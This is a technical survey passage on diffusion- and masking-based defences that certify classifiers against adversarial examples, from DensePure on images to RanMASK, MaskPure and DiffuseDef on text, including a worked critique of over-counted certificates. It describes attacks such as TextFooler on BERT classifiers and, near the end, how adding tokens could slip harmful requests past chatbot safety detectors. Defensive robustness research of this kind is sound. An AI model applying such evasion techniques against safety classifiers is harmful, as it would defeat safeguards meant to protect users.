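Xiao and colleagues used the same diffusion models and classifiers as Carlini and colleagues and reran the one-step system for comparison. They tested 500 images from each dataset. The table uses the best noise level for each radius, and its last column gives the figures from the original one-step paper.

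| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | DensePure | One step, rerun | One step, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 76.6% | 73.8% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 64.6% | 56.2% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 50.4% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 37.4% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 77.8% | 74.0% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 67.0% | 59.8% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 54.6% | 47.0% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 29.5% |
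| ImageNet, 3.0 | 25.8% | 19.0% | 13.1% |

On ImageNet, DensePure did better at every radius, by about seven points on average. At a radius of 3.0, it slightly beat the best specially trained classifier, which had reached 23.4%. Its standard accuracy was also two to three points higher than one-step denoising's at each noise level.

The CIFAR-10 gain is less certain. In the rerun, one-step denoising scored almost seven points lower at a radius of 0.5 than in the original test, which covered all 10,000 test images. Compared with the original figures, DensePure's advantage disappears at a radius of 0.25 and shrinks to 1.6 points at 0.5, but remains about five points at 0.75 and 1.0. The rerun is the fairer comparison if its 500 images were harder than average, but the original figures are fairer if the rerun was set up less well. Specially trained classifiers were still slightly better than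 DensePure at the two larger radii.

### More votes, more steps and other classifiers

Certified accuracy rose with the number of inner votes, K, on both datasets and had almost levelled off at K = 40. Increasing the number of steps, b, raised certified accuracy with voting but lowered it without voting. Xiao and colleagues suggest that extra steps improve the images but also add randomness, which outweighs the improvement when there is no vote.

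DensePure seems to help weaker classifiers more. In a test at σ = 0.25 with a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 66% to 77% at a radius of 0.25 and from 37% to 50% at 0.75. With an ImageNet Wide-ResNet, it rose from 67% to 72% and from 48% to 61%. With the much larger BEiT classifier, the gain at 0.25 was only two points. Weaker classifiers may benefit more because full runs produce sharp images, which resemble ordinary training photographs more than blurry one-step estimates do. The test probably used few images, since its standard accuracies differ from those in the main results.

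Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) later found no such benefit when they compared the two systems in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. They used ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 trained without extra data. DensePure's certified accuracy was slightly lower than that of one-step denoising at a radius of 0.25 (35.4% compared with 37.5%) and 0.5 (29.3% compared with 30.7%), and slightly higher at 0.75 (26.0% compared with 24.6%).

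### Whether the gain repays the cost

Chen and colleagues estimate that DensePure needs about 300,000 seconds, or three and a half days, to certify one ImageNet picture on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, certifying 500 pictures at a single noise level would take one card almost five years. Even a prediction without a certificate, based on 100 noisy copies, would take about 50 minutes. Certifying a much smaller CIFAR-10 image could still take around 13 hours at the speed Carlini and colleagues measured for their system.

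Xiao and colleagues acknowledge how much computation this takes and suggest a lighter setting, K = 10 and b = 2, which needs 20 diffusion runs per noisy copy instead of 400. On ImageNet, this setting still beat one-step denoising at all three noise levels with two ordinary convolutional networks, so a twentieth of the computation is enough for some of the gain.

Training can achieve much of the same improvement without slowing down every prediction. With one-step denoising, Jang and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier came within three points of DensePure's 42.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0. *Consistency Purification* (2024) replaces the denoiser with a consistency model, a network trained to turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single step. With fine-tuning, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.4% at a radius of 0.25, 62.4% at 0.5 and 35.4% at 1.0. These figures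 are within three points of DensePure's, but at 0.75 the method was almost seven points behind.

DensePure therefore makes most sense for someone who can't change the classifier or the denoiser and needs certificates for only a few images. For a service that has to answer quickly, a gain of a few points in certified accuracy doesn't justify 400 times as many diffusion runs.

### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

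Chen and colleagues drop the separate classifier and let a diffusion model choose the label. They use a class-conditional model, which receives a class y as an additional input when it denoises an image. To classify a picture x, the system adds noise at many levels and measures how well the model restores the picture when given each class. The score for class y is

S(y) = − Σ_t w_t · average of ‖ h(x_t, y) − x ‖²

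where h(x_t, y) is the denoised estimate and w_t is a weight for noise level t. With suitable weights, this score is a lower bound on log p(x | y), up to a constant. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives class y a probability proportional to exp(S(y)). With scores of −2 for "dog" and −3 for "cat", for example, "dog" gets 73%.

Such diffusion classifiers had been robust in earlier tests, but they had no guarantee. Chen and colleagues first proved that the scores can change only gradually with the image, because they are averages over Gaussian noise. This gives a certified radius of at most 0.39. The average was 0.156, even after they removed the low noise levels to increase it. The proof has to assume that the output changes at its maximum rate all the way from the clean image to the attacked one.

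To certify larger radii, they combined the classifier with randomised smoothing, which meant that it had to label noisy copies. Their best version first denoises the noisy copy once to get an estimate x̂. It then adds more noise to the copy, denoises the result once for each class, and picks the class with the smallest

Σ_t w_t · ‖ h(x_t, y) − x̂ ‖²

where the sum covers only noise levels above that of the copy. The table compares this method with DensePure on CIFAR-10. "Purify, then classify" means that a diffusion model cleans the image before an ordinary diffusion classifier labels it.

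| System | Standard accuracy | Radius 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure, classifier trained with extra data | 87.6% | 76.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Purify, then classify | 87.5% | 68.8% | 41.2% | 25.6% |
| Noisy-image classifier, 100 noise levels | 89.5% | 80.7% | 50.8% | 35.2% |
| Noisy-image classifier, 1,000 noise levels | 91.2% | 82.2% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

The version with 1,000 noise levels used a single public diffusion model and no extra data. Its certified accuracy was 70.7% at a radius of 0.5, six points more than DensePure's, and 82.2% at 0.25, compared with 80.3% for Jang and colleagues' fine-tuned system. The newer diffusion model alone doesn't explain the gain. When Chen and colleagues put it in front of an ordinary classifier with one-step denoising, certified accuracy at 0.5 was only 59.76%.

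The probability argument doesn't fully explain the results either. On clean images, accuracy was 44.53% with the weights that make the score a true lower bound on the log-likelihood, and 94.92% with the weights used to train the model.

The computation grows with the number of classes. Using the same noise for every class makes the scores easier to compare, so the system needs fewer noise levels. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it also discards unlikely classes after testing them at a few levels. On the reduced ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 46.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 32.8% at 1.0, compared with 35.4% and 18.6% for DensePure with its ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues had no class-conditional model for 256-by-256 pictures, so they could not compare the method with DensePure's much stronger results at that size.

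They report that certifying one of these pictures takes about 100,000 seconds, a third of DensePure's time. But they used 1,000 noisy copies instead of 10,000, so each copy took about three times as long. They acknowledge that the method is mainly of theoretical interest because it is so slow.

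## From noise on pixels to masks on words

Text classifiers have adversarial examples too. In an example from Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, a sentiment classifier labelled "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" positive, but labelled it negative when "expend" replaced "spend". Like the image defences, the first text purifiers added noise and removed it, but they needed new ways to do both because words aren't numbers.

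### Masking as a kind of noise

Adding a little Gaussian noise to a pixel value gives a similar shade, but moving to the next entry in a numbered vocabulary usually gives an unrelated word. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) gives this as the reason the standard image methods do not transfer directly to text.

Text purifiers instead replace randomly chosen words with a mask symbol, and a masked language model fills them in. BERT, the best-known model of this type, was trained to predict masked words from the surrounding text, so it can undo masking without further training, much as a diffusion model can undo Gaussian noise.

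Masking removes some words and leaves the rest as they were, including any that the attacker changed. Suppose an attacker has changed five words in a text of 40 and the purifier masks 12. All five disappear from only about one copy in 800, but at least one disappears from 85% of copies, which may be enough if the attack needs all five.

The perturbation budget for text is usually the number of words changed. Most of the tests used attacks that send many altered texts to the classifier and read its class scores. TextFooler removes words one at a time to find those that affect the score most, then replaces them with synonyms that lower the correct label's score. It considers a fixed number of candidate synonyms per word, usually 12 or 50. BERT-Attack gets its candidate replacements from BERT, and DeepWordBug misspells words. The main datasets are AG News, with news items of about 40 words in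 four topics, and IMDB, with film reviews of about 220 words labelled positive or negative.

### Randomised ablation

The mathematical guarantee for masking came from work on images. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) considers attackers who can change a few pixels by any amount. The defence keeps k randomly chosen pixels, deletes the rest and classifies what remains. It repeats this many times, with a new random choice of pixels each time, and takes a majority vote.

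If none of the changed pixels survives in a copy, that copy is the same whether it came from the clean image or the attacked one, so it gets the same label. Only copies that contain a changed pixel can get a different label. For an image with h pixels, of which the attacker changed r, the share of such copies is

Δ = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The attack can therefore lower the correct label's share of the votes, p, by at most Δ. The label is safe if

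p − Δ > 0.5

Levine and Feizi had to give deleted pixels a code that differs from every colour, including black. They doubled the number of colour channels, so a grey value s becomes the pair (s, 1 − s) and a deleted pixel becomes (0, 0).

On MNIST, keeping 45 of 784 pixels gave an accuracy of about 97%, and the guarantee covered any change to eight pixels for more than half of the images. On ImageNet, the median guarantee covered 16 pixels. A method from the same period that replaced pixels with random values instead of deleting them had median guarantees of four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet.

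This guarantee suits text well. It requires only that few words change, however large each change is, and language models already have a mask token that stands for a missing word.

### RanMASK: voting on masked texts

RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, adapts the method to text. They trained the classifier on masked texts so that it could label them directly, without refilling the gaps. Earlier guarantees for text assumed that the defender knew which synonyms the attacker would use, whereas RanMASK's guarantee allows for any replacement, including misspellings.

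On AG News, RanMASK classified 91.1% of texts correctly with 90% of the words masked, which left about four words per text. A few words are evidently enough to tell sport from business. On SST2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, accuracy at the same rate was 49.6%, no better than guessing, because whether a review is positive or negative often depends on one or two words. Zeng and colleagues therefore masked only 30% of the words in their attack tests on SST2.

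The amount of masking also affected robustness. On 1,000 AG News texts, RanMASK raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 15.8% without a defence to 55.1%. On SST2, accuracy rose only from 5.4% to 12.9%. Masking improbable words more often, since an attacker may have planted them, raised the SST2 figure to 23.4%.

### The first mask-and-refill purifier

Li, Song and Qiu (2022) added the repair step in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*. Their purifier makes ten copies of a text, masks random words in each and inserts extra masks between words. A single BERT model fills in all the masks and classifies the ten results, and the system averages their class scores. The model first undergoes adversarial training on small changes to its internal word representations.

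On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler with 12 candidates per word was 81.5%, compared with 20.4% for ordinary BERT. With 50 candidates, it was 51.0%, compared with 2.8%. The gains on AG News were smaller, from 32.8% to 61.5% with 12 candidates and from 19.4% to 34.9% with 50.

Using several refilled copies of each review mattered more than the refilling itself. In a test on 100 IMDB reviews, without the joint training, ordinary BERT was 10% accurate under attack. Accuracy was 11% with one refilled copy, 20% with one copy and extra masks inserted, and 72% with ten copies. This may be partly because TextFooler makes hundreds of queries, and with only one random copy per query, a single unlucky draw can let the attack succeed.

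The refilled texts were also far from the originals. In a published example, purification did not remove phrases the attack had introduced, such as "knows that oils can not last", but the classifier still gave the right answer. The attacker had to change many more words than against ordinary BERT, enough to damage the text's meaning.

### MaskPure

Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, built on this purifier and cited DiffPure, the one-step denoiser of Carlini and colleagues, and DensePure as precedents from images. Their system processes each text as follows:

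1. Make 11 copies and mask a random 30% of the words in each.
2. Fill the gaps with a BERT model fine-tuned on texts from the same dataset.
3. Classify each refilled copy with a separate, ready-made BERT classifier.
4. Combine the 11 results.

The fine-tuning is meant to bring a text back towards the kind of writing the classifier was trained on. Unlike Li, Song and Qiu's purifier, MaskPure needs no adversarial training.

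Gietz and Kalita compared three ways of combining the results. The first averages the class scores. The second scores each label by its share of the votes. The third, a one-hot vote, gives the winning label a score of 1 and all others 0. If nine of 11 copies are classified as "sport", the second method gives sport a score of 0.82 and the third gives it 1.

The table shows accuracy under attack. The number after TextFooler is the number of candidates per word, and a dash means the published tests did not include that combination.

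| Dataset | Defence | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, 50 | TextFooler, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None | 37.1% | 16.5% | 29.5% |
| AG News | MaskPure, averaged scores | 68.9% | 53.5% | 63.9% |
| AG News | MaskPure, vote shares | 79.2% | 69.3% | 76.3% |
| AG News | MaskPure, one-hot vote | 87.8% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| IMDB | None | 33.4% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| IMDB | MaskPure, averaged scores | 63.0% | – | 73.0% |
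| IMDB | MaskPure, vote shares | 71.0% | – | 75.0% |
| IMDB | MaskPure, one-hot vote | 78.0% | 64.0% | 82.0% |

Standard accuracy hardly changed, at 95.6% to 96.3% on AG News and 91% to 94% on IMDB. With one-hot votes, MaskPure did much better on AG News than Li, Song and Qiu's purifier, which scored 34.9% and 61.5% under TextFooler.

The AG News tests used 1,000 texts, but the IMDB tests used only 100, so the IMDB figures have standard errors of about four to five points. MaskPure's 82.0% on IMDB is therefore no evidence that it improves on the earlier purifier, which scored 81.5%.

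### How much comes from hiding the scores

The one-hot vote contributes a lot to these results. On AG News under TextFooler with 50 candidates, replacing averaged scores with one-hot votes raised accuracy from 53.5% to 84.0%, with the same masking and refilling.

Vote shares and one-hot votes make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the scores the attacker receives. Given the same 11 copies, both choose the same label, since a one-hot vote gives a 1 to the label with the largest share. Accuracy was 69.3% with vote shares and 84.0% with one-hot votes, a gap too large for chance on 1,000 texts. About half of the 30-point gain therefore came from hiding information from the attacker. The other half, gained between averaged scores and vote shares, may come partly from better labels.

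TextFooler depends on the correct label's score, keeping a synonym if the score falls, say from 0.82 to 0.73. With one-hot votes the score stays at 1 until the label flips, so it doesn't show which replacements are useful. This resembles the image purifiers that seemed strong because they had no usable gradient.

An attacker could get around it by sending the same text repeatedly. Because the masks are random, the answers would show how often each label wins, at least when the vote is close. Someone with a copy of the system can count the 11 votes directly. Against such an attacker, 69.3% is a better estimate than 84.0%, but it is still an upper estimate because TextFooler was not designed for this defence.

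Zeng and colleagues had already found the same effect with RanMASK. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 42.7% with averaged scores and 55.1% with votes. They concluded that voting can mislead attacks that search greedily by score. Gietz and Kalita also acknowledge that voting defences "trick" such searches, and they call for attacks that work against voting.

### A certificate that masks too little

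Gietz and Kalita also describe MaskPure as provably robust. They use a theorem from RanMASK, which replaces Levine and Feizi's condition with

p − β · Δ > 0.5

Here β is the probability that a copy of the clean text gets the correct label, given that the copy contains at least one of the words the attacker will change. Since β is below 1, this condition is easier to meet. The theorem also covers refilling if the language model always fills the same masked text in the same way.

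Consider a text of 40 words with MaskPure's masking rate of 30%, so that 28 words remain, and an attacker who changes one word. The changed word survives in 28 of every 40 copies on average, so

Δ = 1 − C(39, 28) / C(40, 28) = 28/40 = 0.7

Neither paper computes β exactly. Both assume that it is about equal to p. If 95% of the refilled copies get the correct label, the left-hand side is

0.95 − 0.95 · 0.7 = 0.285

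This is far below one half, so the theorem does not certify the text against even one changed word. A better estimate of β could not help, because p − β·Δ is exactly the share of all copies that get the correct label and have the changed word masked. Only 30% of copies have that word masked, so p − β·Δ can never exceed 0.3.

Yet Gietz and Kalita list a median certificate of one word at this masking rate, and even at 10%. This is probably because of how RanMASK counts. Its published algorithm starts with zero changed words and adds one as long as the condition holds. It then returns the first number that fails the condition instead of the last one that passes. For the text above, zero changes pass because 0.95 is more than one half, but one change fails, so the algorithm returns 1.

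The next table compares the published medians for AG News with the largest number of changes the theorem could certify in a 40-word text if the classifier labelled every copy correctly.

| Words masked | RanMASK, published median | MaskPure, published median | Most the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | – | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
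| 70% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | – | 3 |
| 90% | 5 | – | 6 |

At masking rates up to 70%, every published figure is one higher than the theorem allows. The figures at 80% and 90% are possible, but if the same program produced them, they are also one too high. RanMASK's main result on AG News would then be robustness to any change of four words instead of five.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) independently tested RanMASK on AG News at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%. Zeng and colleagues list medians of three and five for these rates, but the setting *CERT-ED* selected for comparison had a median of two. This lower median also suggests the counting error, but does not prove it because the training differed.

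Assuming that β equals p causes a second problem, because an attacker chooses which words to change. Zeng and colleagues checked the assumption by averaging over randomly chosen words. But if the attacker changes the one word that reveals the topic, copies with that word masked will be wrong more often than average. β is then larger than p, and the true bound is lower. Setting β to 1, as in Levine and Feizi's condition, is always safe. For a 40-word text with 90% of the words masked and p = 0.8, setting β to 1 certifies three changed words, setting it to p certifies four, and the published algorithm returns five.

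The idea behind both certificates is sound, and a corrected RanMASK still gives some guarantee at high masking rates. MaskPure could plausibly certify one changed word when it masks 60% or 70% of the words, where its accuracy was 94.0% and 93.1% respectively. This theorem gives no guarantee at the 30% masking rate used in MaskPure's attack tests.

### Inserted and deleted words

Even a correct RanMASK certificate covers only replacements. Inserting one word at the start of a text shifts every later word, which counts as replacing almost all of them. Huang and colleagues solve this by deleting random words without marking where they were. Their certificate covers any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a stated total.

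If each word is deleted with probability q, and the top two labels have vote shares p_A and p_B, the certified number of edits is the largest whole number r for which

q^r ≥ 1 − (p_A − p_B)/2

With q = 0.9, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.55. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, the certificate covers five edits. On AG News, the median certificate covered two edits at a standard accuracy of 93.3%, about the same as RanMASK achieved for replacements alone. Longer texts allowed more edits, with a median of eight on satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words, compared with seven replacements for RanMASK.

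### Noise on hidden states

Gaussian noise can still be used in a text defence, because a language model turns words into numbers, called hidden states. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to these hidden states just before the final classification layer. A small diffusion model, trained on the hidden states of clean texts, then removes it. DiffuseDef denoises ten noisy copies this way and averages the results. Only the small denoiser has to run ten times, whereas RanMASK and MaskPure run a whole language model for every copy.

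The purifier adds one step's worth of noise, with a standard deviation of only 0.01, but takes five denoising steps. It treats the hidden state of an attacked text as if it were already noisy, whereas DiffPure removes only as much noise as it has added.

On 1,000 AG News texts, an adversarially trained BERT classifier was 54.7% accurate under the TextFooler attack. Adding DiffuseDef raised this to 84.5%, while standard accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 94.8%. On IMDB, accuracy under the same attack rose from 44.2% to 82.1%. The attacker received averaged scores here, so hidden votes cannot explain the gain. But each query used fresh noise, which can make small score differences between candidate words hard to measure.

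Li, Zhou and colleagues also tested two attacks that use the model's gradients. But Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* that nobody has yet attacked DiffuseDef, MaskPure or Li, Song and Qiu's purifier by computing gradients through the purifier itself. Attacks of that kind lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by more than 20 points, so the text results may also overstate robustness.

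### Text purification with large language models

Some newer purifiers use a large language model to clean the text directly. *Adversarial Text Purification* proposed this in 2024, and *ExplainableGuard* (2025) adds a written explanation of each correction. In one example it changed "gurl" back to "girl", and in another it identified "hate" as a word planted to reverse a review's sentiment. Such a purifier looks for the attacker's changes instead of masking words at random. It must then decide whether a suspicious word was the author's own, and a mistake could reverse the meaning of an unaltered text.

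Random masking has spread to other tasks. *RobustMask* (2025) uses it to certify systems that rank documents, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses it to certify safety detectors, which decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested defences against a strong attack with full access. Most of the deterministic defences had almost no robustness, while those that randomly mask or replace parts of the text still had a measured robustness of more than 60%. They consider the second figure misleading because the attacker could add 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which should be enough to make a harmful request look harmless. The randomness had probably only made a successful attack harder to find.

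Their certificates are much weaker. With random token replacement, a detector based on GPT-4o could withstand an average of 2.02 changed tokens on a standard set of harmful requests.
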